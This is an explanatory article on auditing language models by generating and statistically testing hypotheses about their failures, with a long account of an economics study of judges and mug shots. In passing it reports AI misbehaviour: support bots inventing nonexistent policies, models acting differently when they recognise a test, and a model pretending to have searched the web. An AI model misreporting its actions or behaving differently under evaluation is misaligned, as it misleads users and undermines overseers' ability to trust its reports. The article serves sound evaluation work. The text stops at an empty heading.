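# Generating and testing hypotheses about when language models misbehave

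## What it means to generate a testable hypothesis about a model

Companies that build language models cannot list in advance the prompts a model will handle badly, so they learn about its faults from tests, complaints and reading large numbers of answers. Hypothesis generation is a way to get general knowledge from this material. A person or a second model reads many answers from the model under study, called the target model, looks for a pattern in the bad ones and writes it down as a sentence. The hypothesis is then tested on answers that were not used to write it.

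OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case from start to finish. After the company released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI now had a pile of answers containing these words, but it found the pattern only some months later, with GPT-5.4, when it noticed that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Written as a sentence, the pattern is that ChatGPT mentions goblins more often when the user has selected the Nerdy personality.

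That sentence could have turned out to be false. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses, so if the setting made no difference (if, say, the model had simply picked up an internet fashion), about 2.5% of goblin mentions should have come from Nerdy responses. The actual share was 66.7%, or roughly 78 times as many goblin mentions per response with the setting as without it. A stricter test would repeat the count on responses collected after someone wrote the sentence, though with a gap this wide the result is hardly in doubt.

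### Failure cases and failure modes

A failure case is a single prompt and answer in which the target model misbehaves, while a failure mode is a condition under which it misbehaves more often than it otherwise does. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* and add that anecdotes do not imply a pattern. This is easy to forget when an example is vivid.

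Two examples come from customer service. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) ordered it to pay him $812.02. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind it was. In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were logged out when they switched devices. A support bot signing itself "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy, but Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) reported that no such policy existed.

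The Air Canada case involved a refund and the Cursor case didn't, but together they can't show whether support bots are especially likely to go wrong over refunds, because neither comes with a count of correct answers. Suppose a company has collected 40 answers in which its support bot invented a policy, and 30 of them concern refunds. If three quarters of all customers ask about refunds, we would expect 30 out of 40 from a bot with no particular weakness there. If only one customer in ten does, the expected number is 4, and 30 is a strong pattern. The failures are identical in both situations, so distinguishing them requires counting the correct answers too, and those don't lead to complaints.

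In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) draw the same lesson from attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and the field was thrilled. Researchers wrote down the feats that impressed them most without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and his colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

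A single authentic failure case is still useful because it proves that the failure can happen, and for a grave enough failure that may be all anyone needs to know. Most searches also start from single cases. The goblin count, for example, began with a few sightings by one researcher. But a single case can't show that the failure happens "more often than otherwise", as the definition of a failure mode requires.

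### What counts as a hypothesis

In this field, "hypothesis" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) defines it as a description in ordinary language that can sort any example *x* into a positive or a negative class. The description acts as a rule *h*, where *h*(*x*) = 1 if *x* fits it and *h*(*x*) = 0 if not. For example, "The customer asks for money back" sorts prompts, so a company can apply it before the target model has answered.

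Other rules sort prompts and answers together. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after it is altered. In one experiment they made ten small edits to the facts stored in a Llama 3 model. One resulting hypothesis, which can be applied only by reading the answers, was that the original model mostly presented people as entertainers, while the edited model recast them as political figures, often with links to the USSR or Albania.

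A sorting rule becomes a claim about the target model once someone attaches a frequency to it. In the formal definition given by Madras and colleagues, a behavior is the opposite of a null hypothesis, the statement that the model does *not* have the property in question. One of their examples of a null is that the model, when asked to summarize a famous novel, goes over 100 words at most 20% of the time. Enough long summaries would lead a researcher to reject that null, and the rejection is the discovery. For the refund rule, with *F* standing for a failure, the null is

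P(*F* | *h* = 1) ≤ P(*F* | *h* = 0)

or in words, that the chance of a failure when the customer asks for money back is no higher than when the customer asks about something else. The hypothesis is that it is higher. If the data don't allow anyone to reject the null, that does not prove the null true, since there may simply have been too few answers.

Compare two sentences that an auditor might write after reading the same pile of answers:

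- The assistant struggles with difficult customers.
- When a customer asks for money back, the assistant cites a policy that is not in the company handbook more often than it does on other questions.

The first may be right, but no result could count against it. One reader will take "difficult" to mean angry and another will take it to mean confused. "Struggles" could cover anything from a wrong answer to a stiff tone, and there is no comparison group. The second has a condition, a behavior and a comparison, and two people with the handbook in front of them should mostly agree on each. A precise claim also needs data that can test it. In an experiment by Madras and colleagues on completing mirror images, a model proposed that accuracy was higher across a vertical axis than across horizontal or diagonal ones. Every test picture used a vertical axis, so the experiment could not test that comparison.

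### The parts and the numbers

For example, a company might have a prompt bank of 1,000 customer questions. The target model answers each one, and a judge (a person or another model) labels an answer as a failure if it cites a policy that is not in the company's handbook.

The analyst then randomly splits the 1,000 questions into a discovery set of 500, a validation set of 300 and a lock-box set of 200. If the target model answers a question several times, all of those answers go into the same set. Pope and colleagues follow this rule because near-copies in different sets would make the later test too easy.

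The proposer, again a person or a model, sees only the discovery set and writes candidate sentences, including the refund hypothesis. The checker applies the condition in that hypothesis to the 300 validation questions, marking each one as a request for money back or not, without seeing the judge's labels. In Pope and colleagues' pipeline, the proposer typically gets 20 pairs of answers, one from each model, and a separate checker then scores unseen answers from 0 to 100 without knowing which model wrote them.

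Putting the checker's marks beside the judge's labels gives a small table.

| Validation questions | Invented policy | Sound answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for money back | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Asks about something else | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The failure rate is 12% on refund questions and 3% on the rest, but the gap could be luck. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null were true. If the 18 failures were scattered at random over the 300 questions, 12 or more would land among the 100 refund questions about 3 times in 1,000, so the p-value is 0.003. Researchers commonly reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the test.

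A small p-value shows that a difference probably exists, but it is a poor measure of how well the rule predicts failures. One measure of that is accuracy, the share of answers whose label fits the rule. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) uses it to score sentences about which mathematical concepts go with a model's mistakes. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. The refund rule fits 206 of the 300 labels, or 69%, while a useless rule that never predicts a failure fits 282 of them, or 94%.

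AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a checker gives two failures the scores 90 and 40, and two sound answers the scores 60 and 10. The failure has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a failure and a sound answer, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If ties count as half, the refund rule scores 0.68 and the useless rule exactly 0.5.

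The hypotheses that passed the statistical test in Pope and colleagues averaged 0.74 on one prompt bank for a model trained on another model's written-out reasoning, but only 0.59 on a different bank for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. Anyone using the weaker hypotheses to guess which model had written a given answer would often be wrong, even though those hypotheses had passed the test.

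The false discovery rate is the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass the test. Suppose the proposer wrote 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With a cut-off of 0.05, about 5% of the 90 false ones, or 4 or 5, will pass by chance. If all 10 true ones also pass, the final report will contain 14 or 15 hypotheses, and roughly 31% of them will be false even though each one passed at 0.05.

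If the analyst looks at the table above, rewords the hypothesis so that it also covers exchanges, and tests it again on the validation set, the test is no longer fair because the validation answers have influenced the wording. The analyst therefore leaves the lock-box set untouched until the rewording is finished, then uses it once. In this example the lock-box set would contain only about a dozen failures, so the analyst could confirm a large gap but would probably miss a modest one.

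### The order of the work

The first steps are to collect and label answers, then check whether anything about a prompt predicts failure. If nothing does, there may be no pattern to describe, but a proposer will usually write a plausible sentence anyway. It therefore makes sense to look for the pattern and put it into words only after this check.

The tests below are based on those economists use, especially Ludwig and Mullainathan in their 2024 study of judges and mug shots. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a review of measurement with AI, notes that two hypotheses from that study held up on data the researchers had set aside, but warns that a generated hypothesis "is only the beginning". Each test is meant to catch a different mistake.

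| Test | Mistake it catches | What that would look like for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | The pattern was an accident of the discovery set | On new questions, refund requests fail no more often than others |
| Correction for many hypotheses | One sentence out of a long list passed by luck | The refund sentence was the luckiest of 100 |
| Novelty | The sentence repeats what people already knew or would have guessed | The support team has been warning about refunds for a year |
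| Clarity | People apply the sentence in different ways | Half the readers count store credit as "money back" |
| Cause | The condition merely accompanies the real one | Refund questions are longer, and length is the trouble |

Auditors should check whether a hypothesis is novel, even though known faults still need fixing, because the proposer may not have used the data at all. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write hypotheses with and without labelled examples for five tasks, including one on hallucinations and one on truthful hotel reviews. With simple prompting, the best single hypothesis averaged 68.6% accuracy with or without the examples.

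*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for causes. A model had answered an English prompt in Russian. Researchers using an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal workings, had traced this to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. When models were asked to guess the cause, one included it in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and another did so in six. An explanation that is easy to guess may well be true, but finding it is weak evidence that the search method works.

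Cause comes last because it is the hardest part to establish. The usual tool is the counterfactual prompt, a copy of a prompt with only one feature changed, such as a refund question cut to half its length. The goblins show why finding the cause matters. They became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the habit came from training. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and during training the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still produced more goblins than GPT-5.4, when it should have produced fewer if the personality were the whole cause.

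## How economists did it with judges and mug shots

Scientists have strict rules for testing ideas but almost none for coming up with them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to turn idea generation into a procedure that other researchers could repeat. They tried it out on the question of why American judges jail some defendants before trial and send others home.

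The courtroom judges in this study correspond to the target model in an audit, not to the people or models that label its answers. The mug shot and the case file correspond to the prompt, and the decision to jail corresponds to a failure. Auditors have an advantage over the economists because they can ask a language model the same question again with one word changed, while nobody can rerun a hearing.

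### Four criteria

Ludwig and Mullainathan want a hypothesis to be novel, testable, interpretable and empirically plausible. A novel hypothesis adds something to what people already know. A testable one could be shown false by a feasible study, though it is hard to know in advance which studies are feasible. For example, isolating the effect of a musician's sex on hiring looked hopeless until the economists Goldin and Rouse used the fact that some orchestras held auditions behind a screen.

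A hypothesis is interpretable if people understand it well enough to apply it to a new case. People can apply "skin color affects detention" to the next defendant, and they can also look for the effect elsewhere, such as in police stops, where it should be weaker at night because officers can't see drivers as well. "Judges jail the people in this pile more often than the people in that pile" may be true, but people can't apply it to a defendant who isn't in either pile.

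A second reason to want readable hypotheses is that people can check them. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a survey by Liang (2025), describes a study that trained several algorithms to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One algorithm produced readable rules, which classed patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home. The most accurate algorithm, a neural network, might have learned the same pattern or others like it, and the researchers rejected it because nobody could check.

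Empirical plausibility is the weakest of the four demands. Let *y* be 1 if the judge jails the defendant and 0 if not, and let *h*(*x*) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the hypothesis assigns to case *x*. Ludwig and Mullainathan require only that *h*(*x*) and *y* correlate. They don't require proof of cause at this stage, because an experiment that could provide it is expensive and the goal is to decide which ideas to test that way. As a result, they will miss any true cause that doesn't show up in the raw correlations.

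### The data and the predictor

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records of arrests from January 2017 to January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. After dropping unusable records, such as those without a photograph, they had 51,751 cases. Judges had jailed the defendant in about 23% of them.

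They divided the cases into 22,696 for training, 9,604 for validation and 19,009 for the lock box. These add up to 51,309, and the main text doesn't account for the other 442. They split by person rather than by arrest, so that an algorithm could not do well just by recognizing someone from the training data. The lock box also contained 4,759 cases from the last six months of the period, which the economists held out by date. Judges jailed only 15% of defendants in those months, so this part of the lock box came from somewhat different conditions.

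Ludwig and Mullainathan did not use the lock-box cases until the journal had accepted their article. They had run many models on the validation data over the years of writing, and they worried about "researcher overfitting", where the researchers rather than the algorithm overfit the data. When they reran the main analyses on the lock-box cases, a few coefficients changed but the core findings were similar.

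Before looking for any hypothesis, they checked that judges' decisions were predictable at all. One algorithm used the case file (charge, prior record, age and sex) and another, a neural network for images, used only the pixels of the mug shot. Combined, the two reached an AUC of 0.780. The mug shot alone reached 0.625. Since 0.5 is guessing, the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

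of the predictable part of the decisions. By another common measure, *R*², the figure is about 27%. *R*² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, where 0 is no better than giving every defendant the average rate.

Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The network predicts what the judge will do, and the judge has usually seen the defendant's face, so these results don't mean that a face reveals whether someone is a criminal.

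### Whether the pattern was new

At this point Ludwig and Mullainathan had a prediction but no explanation for it. They could still ask whether the prediction was new, and they did so before anyone tried to put it into words.

The economists first tested how well features that researchers already knew about predicted the judges' decisions. Paid raters scored the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together with age, sex and race, these features gave an *R*² of 0.0162. The network's prediction alone gave 0.0331, about twice as much. Both values are low because single yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict. For comparison, the invented refund rule from the earlier example, with failure rates of 12% and 3%, has an *R*² of about 0.032.

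However, a list of known features is never complete, and adding to it means thinking up hypotheses by hand again. So the economists also asked people to guess which defendants the judge had jailed, since a guess should reflect everything a person picks up from a face, including things they can't describe. Each participant saw 50 pairs of real mug shots, matched on sex, race and approximate age, and picked the jailed defendant in each pair. They earned five cents for each correct answer and learned after each pair whether they were right. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their guesses alone gave an *R*² of 0.0025.

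When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the guesses and all the known features at once, the link between the network's prediction and the judges' decisions weakened by only about a ninth. This is decent evidence that the prediction captures something new, but it isn't conclusive. One person's guess about one pair is a noisy measure of what people know, so controlling for it accounts for only part of that knowledge.

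The participants also had no particular experience of courts, so the economists recruited 15 staff members from a public defender's office and a legal aid society. They first asked the staff what judges base their decisions on. The staff mentioned criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and judges' failure to appreciate defendants' circumstances, but race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. The staff then made 360 forecasts from pairs of real mug shots and did much better than the laypeople. Their guesses had an *R*² of 0.0165, almost the same as the network's 0.0166 on those cases.

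The practitioners seem to have picked up something real in the faces, and something different from what the network found. Combining the two sets of predictions raised the *R*² to 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of their separate *R*² values. If both had drawn on the same information, combining them would have added little.

### Putting the pattern into words

Researchers usually explain an image network with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates age, and it highlighted nearly the whole face, because nearly every part of a face changes with age. Even a sharper map would not have shown how each feature affects the prediction, which people need to know. For example, if the map for a network that tells cats from dogs highlights the whiskers, we still can't tell whether longer whiskers make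 the network more or less likely to predict "cat".

Another option is to show people a jailed defendant beside a released one and ask what differs. However, most differences between the two faces will be irrelevant to the judge's decision. If a face had 100 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and only one mattered to the judge, two random faces would differ on about 50. People would easily find a difference, and it would nearly always be the wrong one. More pairs help, but the participants above saw 50 pairs with feedback and still did barely better than chance.

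The economists therefore made artificial pairs in which most of the accidental differences were gone. The steps were as follows.

1. Train a generative adversarial network on the mug shots. This is a pair of networks, one of which produces artificial faces while the other tries to tell them from real ones, until the fakes look convincing.
2. Pick an artificial face and work out which small change would raise the predicted chance of jail the most.
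3. Make that change, but only in ways that still give a realistic face, and repeat many times. (Without this restriction the result has a different score and no longer looks like a person.)
4. Show people the original beside the altered version.

The two faces in one published pair look similar enough to be the same man on different days, but the predicted chance of jail is 13% for one and 41% for the other.

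Before using these "morphs" to study detention, the economists tested them on a question whose answer they knew. They altered faces to look older or younger and told participants only that the images in each pair differed in some hidden way. After some practice, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color. The test was sensible because if participants had been unable to name age, we could have learned nothing from their failing to name a difference in the detention pairs.

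Then 54 new participants each saw 50 detention pairs. Their accuracy was close to chance at first, as with the real mug shots, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. They described the difference with words like "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who didn't know the results sorted the comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two of them agreed on its category. Nearly 40% of the participants had mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

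The participants might all have been wrong about what they were looking at, so a separate group of 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. But the network makes mistakes, and grooming might have been related only to those mistakes and not to what the judges did. The ratings correlated with the judges' actual decisions too. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter.

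### Why the economists didn't name it themselves

Ludwig and Mullainathan refused to interpret the morphs themselves, though it would have been much quicker, because of what they call the "Rorschach test problem". Experienced researchers can find an interesting idea in almost anything, including an inkblot. If the two of them had looked at the morphs and thought of grooming, nobody could have said whether the idea came from the pictures or from them. When strangers who know nothing about the project independently keep giving the same answer, the answer more likely came from the pictures.

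Agreement among strangers isn't enough to show that a pattern is in the pictures, because they may share a cliché. People who believe that scruffy defendants go to jail may say so whatever the pictures show. The later ratings help rule this out, because a cliché with no basis in the pictures would not have correlated with the network's predictions. The procedure also still depended on the researchers, who chose the county, decided to include mug shots and built the tools. And since people supply the names, it can't produce a concept that nobody has yet. Ludwig and Mullainathan give gravity and probability as examples of discoveries it couldn't make.

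### A second round

Grooming explained only a small part of the network's predictions, so there was more to find. But if the economists had made new morphs the same way, people would have named grooming again. They needed pairs that differed in the predicted chance of jail but not in grooming.

Blocking any change in grooming while altering the face would require a grooming score for every artificial face at every step, and a single morph takes hundreds of steps. Collecting human ratings would be too slow. Predicted ratings are available immediately but contain errors, and because grooming and detention are related, those errors would all accumulate in the same direction.

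Instead the economists matched each jailed defendant in the training data with a released one who had the same grooming score, and trained a new network on these pairs alone. They also matched on skin tone, since it is correlated with grooming. Grooming can't separate the two groups in the matched data, so the new network could only learn from other differences. Morphs made with this network still occasionally showed slight differences in grooming. But when 52 participants described the morphs, about 22% of the comments mentioned a wide, round or puffy face, a new feature that the economists called "heavy-faced".

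Judges were more lenient with heavy-faced defendants, detaining the quarter with the heaviest faces at a rate 7 percentage points lower than the quarter with the least heavy faces. I doubt many people would have guessed the direction. After looking at the mug shots, practitioners mentioned grooming a few times and something like heavy-facedness once.

### From correlation towards cause

Grooming might stand in for something else that judges notice, such as drug use, mental illness or poverty. A specific hypothesis makes these alternative explanations easier to list and check. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for mental health and socioeconomic status, and used drug arrests as a sign of drug use. After they controlled for these, grooming and heavy-facedness both still correlated with judges' decisions. The correlation for heavy-facedness also held after they controlled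 for having a baby face, which earlier mock-trial studies had linked to leniency.

Judges might also be reading the face correctly, as a sign of risk. The economists tested this with a rough calculation. When the network's score for a face rose by 10 points, judges jailed about 7 points more often. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest rose by 10 points, they jailed about 6.1 points more often. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, a 10-point rise in the face score would have to come with an 11.4-point rise in rearrests. Among released defendants, it came with a 6.1-point rise. Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but for the face to matter only as a sign of risk, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are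 making a mistake.

They also ran a randomized experiment, using online participants instead of judges. They randomly altered artificial mug shots to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced, and gave each a random charge and criminal record. Participants saw two defendants at a time and chose which one they would rather detain. They tended to choose the one with the worse record, so they were probably taking the task seriously, but they also tended to choose the one who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Looking less well-groomed had about the same effect as ranking 4 percentile points higher in predicted rearrest risk, and looking less heavy-faced had about the same effect as ranking 6 points higher.

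Random assignment rules out the possibility that scruffy defendants had worse records or spoke less confidently in court. But the alteration may still have changed some other aspect of the face along with grooming, and people deciding hypothetical cases at home may not behave like judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the matter, and suggest varying the size of the screen on which a court sees a defendant who appears by video.

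### How much the two features explain

The next table puts the main predictors of judges' decisions side by side, using Ludwig and Mullainathan's figures for the validation set.

| What the prediction uses | Variation in judges' decisions explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Laypeople's guesses | 0.25% |
| Well-groomed and heavy-faced | 0.61% |
| Previously known features | 1.62% |
| All of the above together | 2.18% |
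| The network's score for the mug shot | 3.31% |
| The network's score and all of the above | 3.87% |

Everything that people could name or guess, including the two discoveries, still explains less than the network does from the photograph alone. Liang's survey describes a measure called completeness that expresses this as a single number. It takes the error of a crude baseline, the error of the best available predictor and the error of the model in question, and asks how much of the gap the model closes:

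completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best error)

If the baseline predicts the average rate for every defendant and the network is treated as the best predictor, the two features together have a completeness of 0.61 / 3.31, or about 18%. The procedure found two real parts of the pattern but left most of it unidentified. Ludwig and Mullainathan say they could have continued to a third and fourth feature, but they don't know how many rounds are possible before suitable matches run out.

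The evidence for "well-groomed" is weaker than for "heavy-faced". When grooming was considered alone, each extra point on the nine-point scale went with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower. After controlling for heavy-facedness, the known features and the guesses, the difference fell to 1.0 point and no longer passed the usual 0.05 significance cut-off. Grooming seems to overlap with things researchers had already measured, perhaps because well-groomed people also look more competent. Adding the network's score reduced the difference to 0.2 points, but this is less worrying because the score may already reflect grooming, which would leave a separate rating little to add. For "heavy-faced", the difference was 2.3 points alone, 2.2 with the other controls and 1.1 with the network's score added, and it passed the cut-off every time.

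People also disagreed about who was well-groomed. Two raters' scores for the same mug shot had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.77 for skin tone. The study reduced this noise by averaging nearly 11 ratings per photograph in the validation set. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, such an average has a reliability of about 0.64, where 1 means no noise. Noise of this kind usually makes a link look weaker than it is, so grooming may matter more than estimated. But a single person applying the hypothesis to a single defendant would be close to guessing. An auditor whose hypothesis had the same problem would need many checkers for every answer.

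The evidence from practitioners is also thin. The 360 forecasts came from 15 people in two offices, both on the defense side, so they can't show what prosecutors or judges know. After controls, defendants the practitioners expected to go to jail were 29 percentage points more likely to go, but the standard error was 16 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 60. The comparison of *R*² values that made the practitioners' knowledge look separate from the network's uses the same forecasts and is just as uncertain.

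### What later economists have added

Liang considers the study a proof of concept that machine learning can guide people to simple, readable hypotheses. Her main reservation is that the discovery isn't automated, because people still have to turn the algorithm's output into something testable. She also discusses her earlier work with Fudenberg on how people play simple games of strategy. She and Fudenberg picked out the games where an algorithm predicted players' choices correctly and the standard economic model did not, and noticed that the players in those games were avoiding risk. Adding risk aversion made the model as accurate as the algorithm, and the revised model also predicted play in new games well. By Ludwig and Mullainathan's standards, this method has a Rorschach problem because the researchers spotted the pattern themselves, but the model's success on new games is strong evidence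 that the pattern is real.

In another approach that Liang also describes, Mullainathan and Rambachan use an algorithm to search for anomalies, which are small sets of choices that a given theory cannot explain however one adjusts it. Applied to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the algorithm rediscovered famous counterexamples and found some that nobody had documented. Experiments confirmed that people do choose in those ways. Liang points out that someone still has to group the anomalies and say what they have in common. Similarly, an auditor who has collected cases of a model failing still has to work out which failure mode they share.

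A hypothesis may not hold outside the place where it was found. Liang reports that in research on risk preferences, flexible algorithms beat economic models on the kind of data they had trained on but did worse when they had to extrapolate to another kind. Ludwig and Mullainathan's data all come from one county, so even their lock-box cases can't show whether judges in Chicago or Houston are also easier on heavy-faced defendants.

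Mullainathan, one of the judge study's two authors, expects algorithms to change science well beyond economics. In their chapter *Science in the Age of Algorithms* (2025), he and Rambachan predict that algorithms will formalize the parts of science that now happen out of sight, including the search for new ideas. In a comment on the chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl count the judge study among the "pioneering work" behind it but call the chapter "a manifesto of sorts".

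Naming is the step most open to automation. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that a model like GPT-4 might one day replace the people who describe the morphs. They did not suggest it could replace the network that predicts the decisions, because a language model is unlikely to have seen court records linked to mug shots. Liang thinks this is possible but warns that language models learn from existing writing and may offer only explanations that are already in it. She mentions a method that uses sparse autoencoders to find patterns in text and a language model to name them. She finds its hypotheses, such as that headlines about surprises get more clicks, "more intuitive than surprising".

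## Collecting answers and checking that failures are predictable

Ludwig and Mullainathan worked with a fixed set of court cases, but someone auditing a language model has to choose the prompts, and that choice limits what they can find. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. Using a bank of prompts about personality and values, they generated 135 hypotheses about how the two models differed, and none passed the test. Using a bank of prompts that ask a model to continue a text about a particular person or thing, they found that about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, and those described side effects of the training, namely vaguer and less accurate answers.

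### Choosing the prompts

For failures that are fairly common, the best prompts are usually ones that real users have sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user and let a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They also made forecasts using hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

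Hard prompts can also create misleading patterns. If staff write tricky questions about refunds and ordinary ones about delivery, the bot will fail more often on refunds because of how staff wrote the questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

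Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's traffic. They can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts from private traffic can also be wrong if the replay doesn't reproduce the live system closely enough. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, apparently for this reason.

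A company whose chatbot has no users yet can have a language model play the customers. *DIAL* (2025) suggests checking whether the chatbot's problems occur at the same rate, and in the same mix of types, with these synthetic users as with real ones.

### What to compare, and how many answers to collect

To learn when a support bot invents policies, an auditor can compare the prompts where it did with the prompts where it didn't. To learn what an update changed, the auditor can give both versions of the bot the same prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses this second design to compare pairs of models, with 1,000 WildChat prompts and one answer from each model per prompt. Differences between the prompts can't explain the results, and nobody has to judge which answers are failures, because the auditor knows which model wrote each one. But the comparison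 misses faults the models share, such as when the old and new bots both invent refund rules 12% of the time.

With money for a fixed number of answers, it is usually better to buy one answer each to many prompts than many answers to a few. Suppose there are *N* prompts with *M* answers each, or *T* = *NM* answers in total. The variance of the measured failure rate is

(*M* × *V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub>) / *T*

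where *V*<sub>between</sub> is how much failure rates vary from prompt to prompt and *V*<sub>within</sub> is how much answers to the same prompt vary. For a fixed *T*, this is smallest when *M* is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related measure, assuming that new prompts are free. When prompts run out, rewording them can help. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice exam, where using several wordings of each question eventually halved the error.

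However, one answer is weak evidence of how often a prompt fails. A prompt that fails one time in ten will produce five good answers in a row 59% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore uses prompts' wording and their similarity to other prompts to decide which apparently safe ones to run more times. Repeated runs also show how much of the outcome is luck. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analyzed data in which two Llama models had attempted each of 522 programming tasks at least four times. About 42% of the variation in success was between runs of the same model on the same task, so no one could have predicted it from the task description. An auditor might reasonably collect one answer to most prompts and ten answers each to a few hundred others.

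### Keeping related prompts together

Prompts that resemble each other contain less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school math problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When they came from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula says that *n* prompts in groups of *m* are worth about

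*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated prompts, where *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 here, so 100 problems from 10 templates were worth about 13 unrelated ones.

Related prompts can also leak between the discovery and validation sets. Each of Qiu's original questions had an easy and a hard version, and Qiu first split the templates separately within each difficulty level, then noticed that most of the questions behind one part were also behind the other. The leak hardly changed Qiu's main result, but it could inflate a failure predictor's score, just as repeat arrests could have inflated the mug-shot network's.

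Suppose a company draws 10,000 customer questions from its support bot's traffic and collects one answer to each. It groups questions that come from the same customer or have nearly the same wording, then randomly assigns whole groups to a discovery set of 5,000 questions, a validation set of 3,000 and a lock-box set of 2,000. As in the smaller example earlier, a third of the questions ask for money back. The bot invents a policy in 12% of its answers to those questions and in 3% of its other answers, or 6% overall, so the three sets contain about 300, 180 and 120 failures. The company doesn't know these rates yet.

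### When the pattern describes the judge

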